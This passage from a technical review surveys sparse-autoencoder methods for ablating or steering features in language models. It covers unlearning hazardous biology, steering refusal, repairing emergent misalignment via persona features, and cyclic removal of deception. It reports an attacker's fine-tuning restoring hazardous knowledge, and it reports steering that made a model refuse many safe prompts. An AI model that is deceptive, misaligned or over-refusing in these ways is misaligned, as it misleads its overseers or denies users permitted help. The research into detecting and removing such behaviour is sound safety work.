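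One of their other experiments does test closely related material. They fine-tuned a model on the Harry Potter novels, then used the guardrails at inference to suppress what it had learned from them while keeping knowledge from a fan encyclopedia. The score for knowledge of the novels fell from 33.9 to 1.8, while the encyclopedia score rose slightly, from 35.3 to 37.1. The guardrails also suppressed one set of BBC news articles while preserving most knowledge of another. This is surprising because two samples from the same source should activate most features about equally often. The chosen features may have responded to particular people and events. If so, the result would not carry over to separating safe from dangerous uses of the same biology.

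Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) gave the other reply in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*. They selected features that were active on hazardous biology but rarely on harmless biology, which addresses shared use directly. One version of their method clamps a selected feature only when its strength exceeds a small threshold. The other uses the selected features only as a detector, and when one is active, it clamps a different feature labelled as related to refusal. Both clamping methods again act at inference. The table shows each method's accuracy on all the WMDP-bio questions and the share of above-chance MMLU performance it kept.

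| Method | WMDP-bio accuracy | MMLU performance kept |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.6% | 100% |
| RMU | 31.5% | 100% |
| Clamping above a threshold | 29.9% | 93% |
| Clamping a refusal feature | 27.2% | 88% |

These methods removed slightly more hazardous knowledge than RMU, but also more general knowledge. Khoriaty and colleagues multiply the share of useful knowledge kept by the share of hazardous knowledge removed. The refusal version scores 0.82 on this measure and RMU scores 0.81. Anyone who can't accept losing 12% of a model's useful performance would choose RMU. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is slightly uneven, because they used Wikipedia text to specify what RMU should keep and harmless biology to choose their own features.

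Muhamed and colleagues therefore have the stronger evidence that context can reduce damage. Both studies used versions of the same small model, Gemma-2-2B, and dictionaries from the same collection. Later work on the approach includes *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) and *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026).

### Steering refusal and social bias

Steering without a gate can have large off-target effects. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to make Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini refuse more unsafe requests. They listed the features that were active while the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, tested them on 250 prompts, and chose the one that most consistently increased refusals. At inference they held that feature at a fixed strength throughout and added back the autoencoder's reconstruction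 error.

| Measure | Without steering | Feature held at 10 | Feature held at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Safe prompts refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| Accuracy on school mathematics | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

The steering also made the model more resistant to persuasion over several turns. An automated attacker succeeded in 55.9% of conversations without steering and 32.6% with the feature set to 12. But the model's accuracy in mathematics fell by more than half.

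Over-refusal did not cause that loss, since O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the benchmark answers. Shared use is also an unlikely cause, because solving a school mathematics problem should not require the concept of refusal. For comparison, they amplified a feature related to philosophy, which could reduce benchmark performance even more. One of the resulting answers included the false statement that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. They concluded that the problem comes from the current method of feature steering in general rather than from a conflict between safety and ability.

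Part of the damage may come from the size of the added vector. Holding a feature at 12 adds 12 times its direction even on tokens where it is normally inactive, which may produce activations unlike any the later layers received in training. Comparing the results with those from a random vector of the same length would help separate this effect from the feature's overlap with particular skills. O'Brien and colleagues suggested steering only when a prompt appears unsafe, much as the 2025 unlearning methods act only on suspicious text.

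They also describe a study by Durmus and colleagues, from the same year, that steered features at inference to reduce social biases in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Steering reduced the targeted biases but also lowered the model's general performance. Durmus and colleagues also found that knowing when a feature is active does not always help predict what steering it will do. A feature can therefore seem specific to one bias when people read the texts that activate it, yet change other behaviour when steered.

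General benchmarks alone can miss collateral damage. Tang and colleagues later found that refusals changed after preventative steering, which shows that collateral damage during training can affect safety while barely affecting a knowledge test. They didn't use a dictionary, so the result doesn't show how precise features have become.

### Can a gate be used during training?

Muhamed and colleagues also tested their guardrails against a hypothetical attacker who fine-tunes Gemma-2-2b-it on the WMDP-bio questions to restore or extend the hazardous knowledge. Whenever a training text exceeded the threshold, they clamped the chosen features to a constant, so no gradient could flow back through them.

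When the guardrails were on only during training, accuracy on the questions dropped to about chance and stayed there for roughly six epochs (passes through the data) before gradually recovering. Keeping them on at inference too extended the protection to the seventh epoch. A model that had undergone RMU relearned quickly and eventually did better than the original model after the same fine-tuning.

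This is direct evidence that a gated feature intervention can delay learning, and the recovery fits the earlier argument that an incomplete block only slows it. The training loss stayed much higher on hazardous questions than on MMLU, and Muhamed and colleagues infer from this that the model had to develop new pathways. The higher loss shows that learning was harder, but not how the model learned. The initial drop in accuracy is also hard to interpret, because accuracy fell at first even in ordinary fine-tuning. Muhamed and colleagues attribute that fall to a high learning rate that temporarily undid the model's instruction training.

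MMLU accuracy declined moderately in later epochs when the guardrails were on during training, but not when they were on only at inference. One possible reason is the mismatch between reconstructed and original activations discussed earlier, since the described training procedure passes the autoencoder's reconstruction to later layers.

Gating suits training data that mixes harmful and harmless examples, provided the features can separate them. But deleting the flagged examples is then simpler, so ablation is worth the extra work only if those examples also teach something useful. Datasets that cause emergent misalignment are often harmful throughout, so a gate would either open on nearly every example, which makes it pointless, or miss many of the examples that teach the trait.

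Missed examples matter more in training than at inference. Suppose an ablation completely blocks the concept in 95% of harmful examples, and the gate misses the other 5%. If the model can fit those missed examples only by learning the concept, then with ordinary gradient descent it learns the concept at one-twentieth of the usual speed, but eventually to full strength. Adam-family optimisers may shorten the delay.

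Negative clamping is also risky during training. In the single-number model of preventative steering, subtracting a trait can make the weights produce more of it. Clamping prevents the model from compensating through the clamped feature, but later layers could still learn to add the missing direction back. Zeroing or projection gives them less to compensate for. Farrell and colleagues found that zeroing does little at inference, but it may still work during training. In Enkhbayar's experiment, which lacked controls, zeroing worked only during fine-tuning.

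### How training can hide or move the damage

An ablation at inference removes the same information every time the model runs. When the ablation is applied during fine-tuning, the weights can adapt to the missing information, and the damage may appear only after the ablation is turned off.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, projecting out d = (1, 0) removed 36% of the squared length of a wanted direction g = (0.6, −0.8). Suppose a later layer reads the activation along g, and the training task requires that reading to be 1. With the projection on, the reading falls to 0.64. Because the projection keeps the horizontal part of the activation at zero, training can change only the vertical part of the direction the layer reads along. Changing that direction from (0.6, −0.8) to (0.6, −1.25) restores the reading to 1, so the training loss is no higher than it would be without the projection.

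Removing the projection restores the horizontal part and brings the reading to 0.36 + 1 = 1.36. If training has fully compensated in this way, the reading after removal is always one plus the collateral damage, so a 36% shortfall during training becomes a 36% excess in use.

The damage can also move to a different behaviour. The original reader gave a reading of zero for the unwanted concept, c = (0.8, 0.6), because the two directions were perpendicular, but the adapted reader gives −0.27. Unless the training data contain enough examples of the concept to correct this, the skill will work less well whenever the concept is present.

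Training cannot always compensate for a blocked feature, because some tasks need the concept itself. In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, for example, training produced no adequate substitute for the blocked mortality-related features.

Ablating during training also has an advantage over ablating at inference for skills that the fine-tuning data do not use. Fine-tuning does little to adapt those skills to the ablation, so they can return when it is removed, whereas an ablation at inference affects them for as long as it stays on. To find the remaining damage, people need to test the model after removing the ablation, because the adapted reader in the example would get a perfect score with it still on. They need to test both the training task and tasks that use related knowledge.

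## How are the features chosen, and what if their labels are wrong or missing?

Before an ablation, researchers have to choose which features in a dictionary of thousands or millions to remove. They usually rank the features by a score, label the top ones by reading the texts on which they are most active, and pick those whose labels fit the unwanted concept. Most of this evidence shows when a feature is active, but the result of an ablation depends on how the feature affects the model.

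### From a ranking to a shortlist

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) applied this procedure to GPT-4o and then steered the model with the top features to see which ones changed its behaviour. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated it on four open models. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security, and fine-tuned a second copy on sound advice in the same field. They ran both copies on 44 prompts that tend to bring out harmful answers and gave each feature the score

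Δᵢ = average zᵢ in the harmful copy − average zᵢ in the sound copy

Comparing two copies of a model trained on the same subject cancels out features that changed only because of that subject. Ustaomeroglu and Qu instead compared the harmful model with the original, so features for finance could also rank highly after training on bad financial advice.

For each field, Vetter and colleagues kept the 200 features with the largest positive scores and the 200 with the largest negative scores. They took labels from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, or had GPT-5-mini write them from the texts that activated each feature most. Most labels were unrelated to harmful behaviour. They then hand-picked about 30 features per model whose labels mentioned things like jailbreaks, manipulation, sarcasm or refusal.

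They then steered the sound copies with each candidate feature at inference. For each feature, they found the highest share of misaligned answers it produced while at most 10% of answers were incoherent. The table shows the average of these shares across features. The comparison group is 50 random features from the same top-200 list.

| Model | Chosen by label | Random from the same list |
|---|---|---|
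| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |

Reading labels clearly improved the selection, but only 20% of the candidates induced emergent misalignment, and a feature's rank did not correlate with how well it steered.

False positives are hard to avoid because a dictionary has many features and few of them matter for a given concept. Suppose 20 features in a dictionary of 131,000 matter, and a test finds all 20 but also passes 1% of the others. It returns about 1,330 features, of which 1.5% are correct. Researchers therefore need either a very selective test or a second, more direct test of the features that pass.

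Steering towards a trait is also an imperfect way to choose features for ablation, because a feature that can cause the trait may not be the one that produces it in a particular model. Vetter and colleagues found that subtracting the features that best induced misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to repair misaligned models across all three fields. Subtracting a different Gemma 2 feature brought misalignment close to 1%.

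### Ranking by change or by effect

A feature that changes a lot after fine-tuning doesn't necessarily cause the new behaviour. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, OpenAI, December 2025) compared ranking features by this change with ranking them by their estimated effect.

Their method starts from a prompt and an answer that the model gave to it. For each feature direction, they ask how much less likely the answer would become if they replaced the activation's component along that direction with its average value. Running the model once for each of two million features would take too long, so they approximate the result from a single gradient:

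δᵢ = −(g·dᵢ)((h − h̄)·dᵢ)

Here g is the gradient of the answer's loss with respect to the activation h, and h̄ is the average activation. Suppose the activation exceeds its average along dᵢ by 2, and g·dᵢ is −0.5, so moving further along dᵢ would make the answer more likely. Then δᵢ is 1, so removing the excess would raise the loss by about 1. A second feature might exceed its average by 10 and still score zero because the answer does not depend on it, yet a ranking by activation could put it first.

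To isolate the unwanted behaviour, Dupre la Tour and Mossing sampled a good and a bad answer to the same prompt and subtracted the good answer's score from the bad one's. They collected 35 pairs from a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information, and 148 from a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have. For each model, they steered with the top 100 features from both rankings at inference.

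In both cases, the ranking by attribution contained more features that could steer a model towards or away from the unwanted behaviour, and the average effect was larger. The method also needs only one model, provided that the model sometimes behaves well and sometimes badly on the same prompt.

The formula uses the decoder direction but not the encoder, so it suits projection better than zeroing. It is also a linear approximation, so it can fail when the model's response changes sharply between the current and average activations.

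Guo and colleagues explain why scores based on activations alone can mislead. They prove that activations and outputs observed on natural prompts generally don't determine what an intervention will do. Natural prompts move the activation only in certain directions. Two models could give the same outputs for all of those movements and still respond differently when an intervention pushes the activation in another direction, so no statistic computed from the observations could distinguish them.

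If two coordinates of an activation are always equal and the model's output depends only on the second, the first predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone has no effect. The same problem can arise when a concept is split across several features that fire together.

Guo and colleagues divide the gap between a linear probe's prediction and the true first-order effect into three parts. The first arises when the model's response is curved, so that the slope across prompts differs from the slope at any one prompt. The second arises when a feature varies together with something the edit leaves unchanged, as in the two-coordinate example. The third applies to ablation, which subtracts different amounts on different prompts. If the model is more sensitive where the subtraction is larger, the average effect differs from the average sensitivity multiplied by the average subtraction.

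They then tested the predictions on four models, each with a dictionary for one layer, using tasks such as naming capitals, giving antonyms and doing simple arithmetic. Among the single-feature ablations that changed the output, the gradient correctly predicted whether the answer would become more or less likely in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for the probe. The probe did worse than random guessing partly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no change as wrong, and the probe predicted no change for any feature that was inactive on the last token.

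In one example, Gemma-2-9B completed a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Zeroing the feature that a statistical method had ranked first for this task barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Zeroing the feature ranked 23rd raised the probability from 0.349 to 0.403, although that edit was a quarter as large. Guo and colleagues selected this example afterwards, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

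Gradients also worked better for choosing whole sets of features. For every model and task, ablating sets chosen by gradient changed the answers to new prompts more than ablating sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients. Choosing by gradient also had a larger effect on average than the more elaborate method behind the Turkish example in three of the four models. All of these experiments took place at inference and concerned short factual or mechanical answers. The results may not carry over to traits like deceptiveness, which show up over many sentences and have no single correct token to score.

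*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise found that the features with the highest statistical scores were not the best for steering. Features whose directions were similar to a probe for the concept steered about as well as the top-scoring ones, so adding them to the list may recover parts of a split concept.

### What a label can miss

The same feature ranked first by attribution in both of Dupre la Tour and Mossing's cases. Steering with it also had a stronger effect than steering with any other feature on either list, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement of users' beliefs by 40%. GPT-5 described the texts that most activated the feature as "long-form political argumentation". It described the answers produced by steering with the feature as "provocative, aggressive, and incendiary".

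Someone looking for the cause of harmful health advice would probably skip a feature labelled as political argument. The tokens that the feature's direction promotes, such as "outrage", "screaming" and "evil", would have been a better clue. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* labelled its "toxic persona" feature using broader evidence from documents in the model's original training data, chat conversations and text the model wrote when steered.

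Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured how often the two kinds of evidence agree. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens that its decoder direction most promotes. The feature's input score is the share of its most activating tokens that appear on this list. To get its output score, they amplified the feature after the neutral opening "In my experience," and measured how much more likely the highest-ranked token from the list became. They scored 100 random features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models.

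Few features had both high input scores and high output scores. High input scores were common in early layers and high output scores in late ones. One feature in an early layer was active on the word "primary", but steering towards it never made the model write about anything primary. At high steering strength, the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary".

Arad and colleagues recommend discarding features with low output scores before steering. On AxBench, a standard test of steering, they report that this made features two to three times as effective as in the original AxBench paper. Compared with their own unfiltered results, the score rose from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer (86%) and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another (21%). AxBench pairs each concept with one feature, so discarding a feature appears to drop its concept from the average too. The filter takes little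 compute and identifies features that won't work, but it doesn't supply replacements.

It could also reject useful features. All the features that induced misalignment in Vetter and colleagues' experiments came from middle layers, which scored low on both measures. A trait can change what a model says without making any particular list of words more likely.

A missing label is easier to overcome than a missing feature. Scores based on activation or attribution don't use labels, so ranking features by these scores can find an unlabelled one. If the dictionary has no feature for the concept, the ranking still produces a top 100, and the highest-ranked feature may be one that only correlates with the concept but has a plausible label. You can't tell from the ranking alone whether the dictionary has a feature for the concept, which is one reason to test the features directly.

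### Traits that depend on a feature weakening

Fine-tuning may produce an unwanted trait partly by weakening features that held it back, and a search for features that became stronger would miss these. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, also from December 2025, examined the 1,000 features in GPT-4o that weakened most after training on bad advice. The experiment steered misaligned models towards each feature at inference to test whether this would restore good behaviour.

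Several features repaired misaligned models. The most effective was the one that had weakened most, which brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every misaligned model tested. All the other repairing features increased incoherence. OpenAI calls the most effective one the "assistant persona" feature. It is most active on instructional web pages and, in conversations, on the marker that opens each of the assistant's messages.

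Subtracting many of the best repairing features from the original model did little to make it misaligned. The "toxic persona" type of feature could both cause misalignment and repair it. OpenAI concludes that some features drive misalignment while others protect against it. Vetter and colleagues also repaired open models by restoring weakened features, so the result isn't limited to GPT-4o.

Finding protective features requires searching far down the ranking of weakened features. The ten most effective ranked between 1 and 950, and only four were in the first 200. Their labels would not have helped much in finding them, since they included "sad news" and "quotes in official announcements".

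Ablating a protective feature at inference would remove its protection. The effect during fine-tuning is harder to predict, because projecting out the feature's direction stops the gradient from weakening it there, but the later layers also learn to work without it. Another approach is to subtract the protective direction during training and restore it afterwards. The single-number model of preventative steering predicts that this would put less pressure on the weights to weaken the feature, but OpenAI's experiment did not test that prediction.

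In Ustaomeroglu and Qu's training experiments, their penalty prevented less misalignment when they shuffled which features it treated as harmful and which as protective. A list of features therefore needs to mark each one as harmful or protective.

### When a matching feature never fires

Zeroing a feature can be useless even when its direction is nearly right. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tested this in a small artificial model whose true concept directions are known. The model had to fit 32 concepts into eight dimensions and kept only 22. Bal trained dictionaries of 128 features on the model's activations and matched each of the 22 concepts to the closest decoder direction, counting a cosine of at least 0.90 as a match.

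He then presented each concept alone 500 times and recorded how often its matched feature was active. He also zeroed the feature and compared the change in that concept's output with the average change in the other concepts' outputs, then repeated the comparison with steering.

In a well-trained dictionary, all 22 concepts had a successful match, but two of the matched features were never active when their concept was present, despite cosines above 0.9999. In a deliberately poor dictionary, 17 of the 22 closest features never fired. Bal's abstract describes these 17 as 77% of the features that passed the 0.90 standard, but dictionaries trained with that setting matched only about 11% of concepts that closely, so most of the 17 must have been loose matches. When he retrained both dictionaries with a more reproducible procedure, the inactive features were 2 of 22 successful matches in the good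 dictionary and 3 of 18 in the poor one.

The near-perfect matches failed because the model had stored some concepts as opposites along one line. If concept A lies along d and concept B along −d, a dictionary needs only one direction for both. The encoder gives only positive strengths, so the feature is active for A but not for B, and zeroing it has no effect on B. Steering with a negative multiple of d does produce B. Across five such pairs, steering changed the intended output 143 to 310 times as much as it changed the other outputs on average.

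Projection carries the opposite risk. It removes the component along d whatever its sign, so projecting out A also erases B, and none of the texts that activate the feature would mention B. Steering away from A would strengthen B.

Bal also examined a published dictionary for GPT-2 small. He estimated directions for 83 concepts, using eight positive and eight negative prompts for each. Only seven concepts had a feature whose cosine with the estimated direction was at least 0.5, and one of those seven features never fired on its concept. The other 76 concepts may have no feature of their own, or the estimated directions may be inaccurate because they came from so few prompts. The nearest feature to a concept may also have little to do with it, since one feature was the closest match for eight different concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law.

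The artificial model is far simpler than a language model, and Bal worked alone with only a few trained dictionaries, so the percentages probably won't carry over. But the check is easy to run, because counting how often a feature fires on examples of its concept requires no intervention.

### Filtering out chance associations

When someone tests thousands of features against a behaviour, some will appear related to it by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, adapted a statistical method called the knockoff filter to this problem. It creates a fake copy of each feature that has the same correlations with the other features as the original does but was generated without reference to the behaviour. A classifier then receives both the real features and the fakes. Each feature gets the score

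Wⱼ = |weight of feature j| − |weight of its fake|

A feature that tells the classifier nothing new is as likely to lose to its fake as to beat it. The number of features with large negative scores therefore gives an estimate of how many large positive scores are due to luck. The filter chooses the smallest threshold t for which

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) ÷ (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q

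and keeps the features with scores of at least t. Setting q to 0.1 limits the expected share of false selections to 10%. In a test with film reviews, the filter kept 129 of 512 features from Pythia-70M.

Enkhbayar later used the same filter in his study of warning-labelled code. Of 47 features that were highly active when the model wrote vulnerable code, 11 passed at q = 0.1, including the four he ablated. That is close to the minimum, because the formula can't return fewer than ten features at this setting. With 11 selected, no fake can have exceeded its original by the threshold, since even one would raise the formula's result to 2 ÷ 11, which is above 0.1.

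The guarantee depends on how realistic the fakes are. Enkhbayar draws them from a bell-shaped distribution, but a real feature's strength is zero on most tokens and occasionally large. He also tests only the most active features, so he could miss a rare one that matters.

Enkhbayar's conclusion that the rejected features are mostly noise goes too far. The filter limits false positives but doesn't measure how many true features it rejects. It also tests whether a feature adds information beyond the others. If two features carry the same part of a concept, neither adds much beyond the other, and the filter may drop both. An ablation should remove such features together. Some of the 36 rejected features could be the alternative pathways that Enkhbayar blames for the failure of his ablation at inference.

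Passing the filter shows association, as he acknowledges, and the cause remains open.

### What a wrong choice costs during training

Ablating a false positive removes something that the unwanted behaviour didn't depend on. Removing a few random directions would do little harm, because they barely overlap with anything worth keeping. But a false positive near the top of a ranking is usually there because it occurs together with the behaviour, which makes it more likely to matter for the task. Adding hundreds of doubtful features to be safe could therefore remove what the model is supposed to learn.

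A false negative leaves the unwanted solution available. Some false negatives appear only after training has begun, because a feature that played no part in the original misaligned model may cause misalignment once the ablation blocks the others. Ustaomeroglu and Qu saw something like this when misalignment returned during prolonged training. They repeated their search on the newly misaligned model and found a different set of features at the same layer that could steer its behaviour. When they trained again with a penalty on both sets, misalignment stayed lower.

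The training loss doesn't reliably reveal either error. If the fine-tuning data never use a lost ability, losing it doesn't affect the loss, and if they do use it, the weights may compensate. An unwanted solution that remains available lowers the loss just as it would in ordinary training. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's penalty, at high strength, reduced misalignment from 40% to 2.8% when the training data were bad financial advice, but the final training loss rose only modestly, so the loss alone would hardly have shown the difference between the two models.

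Their results also show how much the choice of features matters. They first ranked features by how much each had changed. They then kept those that could induce misalignment in the original model and repair it in the misaligned one, and compared these at steering strengths that kept incoherence within a fixed limit, which left 20 features. Penalising random features, or simply those that had changed most, reduced misalignment only partially or not at all.

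### Checks before a training run

The most direct way to check a candidate feature is to ablate it in a model that already has the trait. For concept ablation fine-tuning, this usually means first fine-tuning a copy without the ablation. The test should use the same operation as the training run, since steering a feature can change the model's behavior even when zeroing it does not. It should also measure abilities the model should keep, including ones close to the concept.

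A drop in the unwanted behaviour means little without a comparison, because ablating any active feature disturbs the model. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a good control. The researchers had found 26 features in Llama-3.3-70B that seemed to help the model notice and correct its own mistakes. At inference, they ablated these features and, separately, three sets of 26 random features that were active about as often and as strongly, using the same prompts and random seeds. Self-correction fell only when they ablated the original 26. Both kinds of ablation had similar effects on the quality of the model's first attempts, so the damage to first attempts was not specific to the chosen features.

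A random baseline can also test the dictionary as a whole. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained autoencoders with versions in which part of the network stayed at or near its random starting values. The fully trained ones were significantly better in only 20 of 30 comparisons on editing the model's behaviour, and in 21 of 30 on classifying concepts with a single feature. Each version had only three training runs, so real differences in the other comparisons could easily have gone undetected. But a successful edit is weaker evidence for a dictionary's features if a partly random dictionary can do almost as well.

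Ablating candidates one at a time can miss features that can substitute for each other, so they are worth ablating in groups too. Even then, a test at inference may not predict what happens during training. Enkhbayar's four features would have failed an inference test, yet zeroing them during fine-tuning appeared to work. A short pilot of the actual fine-tuning, repeated with the same number of matched random features, would be more informative. An incomplete ablation may only delay learning, so the pilot should continue until the training loss levels off, and the trait should be measured after the ablation is removed.

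## Does a dictionary stay valid while the model is being trained?

The dictionary's autoencoder learned to reconstruct the original model's activations, so the dictionary, like any check made before training, describes the model as it was then. Fine-tuning changes the activations, the texts on which each direction appears, and how later layers respond to that direction. A feature that matched the unwanted concept at the first training step may therefore match it less well at the thousandth.

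After light fine-tuning, a dictionary can often still reconstruct most activations. It is less certain that its features still represent the same concepts. Ablating a concept during training also puts pressure on the model to represent it elsewhere.

### How a dictionary goes out of date

One effect is that reconstruction error rises. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, derive how much of the rise comes from keeping an old dictionary. They use a simplified autoencoder that projects each activation onto a fixed number of directions. Let P₀ be the best projection for the original model, Pₜ the best one for the model after training, and Σₜ the covariance matrix of the new activations. The extra squared error from keeping the old directions is

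staleness penalty = tr[(Pₜ − P₀) Σₜ]

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. For example, suppose activations in two dimensions have a variance of 4 along one axis and 1 along the other, and the autoencoder keeps only the first axis. Its error is 1. If training rotates the activations by 30 degrees, the old direction gives an error of 1 + (4 − 1) sin² 30° = 1.75. Had the two variances been equal, the rotation would have cost nothing, so a stable error doesn't prove that the directions have stayed put.

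Features can also change meaning during fine-tuning. The encoder's weights stay the same, but different texts may now produce the activations a feature responds to. Later layers may also learn to use the feature's decoder direction for something else. Either change can make the feature's old label wrong without raising the reconstruction error.

Finally, training can rebuild the concept along other directions. Ordinary fine-tuning may do this by accident, but an ablation encourages it, because gradients still flow through every direction that the ablation doesn't remove.

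Rising error doesn't affect a projection, but the projection fails if the concept's direction rotates. If the projected direction matched the concept perfectly at first, a rotation by an angle θ makes the leakage sin² θ, which is 3% at 10 degrees, 25% at 30 and 50% at 45. Zeroing a feature also fails if the encoder stops activating the feature on the right tokens.

### How well dictionaries carry over to fine-tuned models

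The simplest test is to apply a dictionary trained on the base model to a fine-tuned version. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (2024), did this at inference for the middle layers of three models and their chat versions. Running Mistral-7B's chat version on the base dictionary's reconstructions raised its next-token loss from 1.70 to 1.80, compared with 1.78 for a dictionary trained on the chat version. But the base dictionary needed more active features per token and explained 61% of the variance, while the chat dictionary explained 69%.

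Qwen1.5-0.5B gave similar results, but the dictionary for the first version of Gemma 2B failed on that model's chat version, probably because the two models' weights differ by an unusually large amount. Kissane and colleagues also excluded tokens with very large activations (fewer than 1% of tokens), which the transferred dictionaries reconstructed badly. Most of their tests used general text, so they provide little evidence about rare behaviours that chat training introduced.

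Heavier fine-tuning can make a dictionary unusable. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) trained a dictionary on CLIP's final image activation and then fine-tuned the model to classify ImageNet photos. The fraction of variance the dictionary left unexplained rose from 0.22 to 1.28, which is worse than always predicting the mean activation. Only 19% of the features active in the original model stayed active.

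How well a dictionary holds up also depends on the layer's depth. Gupte and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B for five generations, each on text written by the previous one, and trained a control for equally long on fresh human text. The original layer 5 dictionary stayed about as accurate on the model trained on generated text as on the control, but the layer 19 dictionary's accuracy fell further below its accuracy on the control with every generation. This test is harsher than most fine-tuning, since by the fifth generation the model's perplexity on real text was 1.46 times the control's. The comparison also measures only the drift beyond what continued training on human text would cause.

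Reinforcement learning may change features less, although here too the change is greatest in late layers. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, followed Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct through 13 checkpoints of training on mathematics. The largest change in any feature's average strength was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27, and only about ten features changed substantially. About 86% of the total strengthening happened in the first 50 steps, so the dictionary should be checked early in a run. Because their dictionary was trained on activations from all the checkpoints, the study doesn't show how well a dictionary trained only on the original model would have stayed valid.

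*SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) similarly found that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematical reasoning mainly shifted a small subset of features. This is only partly reassuring, because those features could be the ones that matter for ablation.

How the features change also depends on the training objective. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of training three small models on human preferences. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, tended to rotate features that the original and trained models shared. A related method, ORPO, weakened them, while two others, PPO and SimPO, left them largely unchanged. The pattern varied between model families.

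Rotation is a particular problem for projection because the frozen direction no longer points along the feature. But these findings need replication. Sinha and colleagues trained their autoencoders on only 200,000 tokens, and they report a dictionary size of 4,096 but track a Llama feature numbered 15,132. ORPO also cut the Llama model's score on a conversation benchmark from 6.33 to 2.12, so the weakened features may reflect general damage to the model.

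### Repeated removal of deception

Unlike the studies of transfer, *Cyclic Ablation* (Kapelko, 2025) tried to remove a concept, deception, from DistilGPT-2, a model with 82 million parameters. Kapelko alternated ablation with training that reintroduced the concept. Deception meant answering falsely when the prompt required a false statement. GPT-4 wrote the data, 1,000 truthful and 1,000 deceptive statements.

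Kapelko first trained autoencoders on the whole residual stream, which caused a catastrophic rise in perplexity, and then switched to the MLP sublayers of layers 2 and 3. Each cycle began by scoring every feature:

score = strongest activation on deceptive statements ÷ (average activation on truthful ones + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Kapelko then removed up to 50 of the highest-scoring features by setting their decoder weights to zero, stopping sooner if perplexity rose past a limit. Next came up to five epochs of fine-tuning on the deceptive statements alone.

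In the first version of the experiment, Kapelko blocked the same feature numbers throughout. Perplexity rose as high as 120 after the first round of fine-tuning, and Kapelko concluded that even a few epochs had made the old dictionary invalid.

The final version scored the features again in each cycle. The deception score dropped sharply after every ablation and recovered within a few epochs, often rising above its earlier level. Sometimes the function returned to features that Kapelko had already removed, so later scoring had to exclude them. Over ten cycles the deception score showed no lasting decline, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from about 41.5 to 56.5.

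The result and the return of misalignment under Ustaomeroglu and Qu's penalty both fit the prediction that training can rebuild a concept outside the ablated features. But Kapelko's experiment leaves several other explanations open.

Kapelko doesn't say whether the autoencoders were retrained between cycles. If they were, the old feature numbers would have referred to unrelated features, because separately trained autoencoders number their features arbitrarily, as Du and colleagues note. That could explain the perplexity of 120 even if no feature's meaning had changed. If the autoencoders weren't retrained, the later scores came from a dictionary that Kapelko had already judged invalid.

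As defined, the deception score also compares feature activations rather than counting false answers, so a recovery in the score could partly reflect changes in when the features fire.

The rise in perplexity is hard to attribute to the ablations. Perplexity rose mainly during the fine-tuning phases, and repeated training on 1,000 narrow statements would probably make a small model worse at predicting Wikipedia text even without the ablations. Ablating random features in a parallel run would have helped separate the two causes, and Kapelko acknowledges that this control is missing.

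The fine-tuning in Kapelko's experiment also rewarded the removed behaviour directly and offered nothing else to learn, which is the least favourable case for ablation. In concept ablation fine-tuning, the concept is often incidental to the task, so the experiment is weak evidence that ablation would fail there. It is still a good reason not to rely on a frozen list of features.

### How long trait directions last

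A trait's direction may stay valid for longer during training than the details of a dictionary. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) tested this without an autoencoder in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*. They computed persona vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B, then used the vectors to steer later versions of the model at inference.

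Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and early ones could still steer the finished chat model. Results were broadly similar in a second model, Apertus-8B, except that "evil" vectors from before 13 trillion tokens of pretraining had almost no effect on the chat version.

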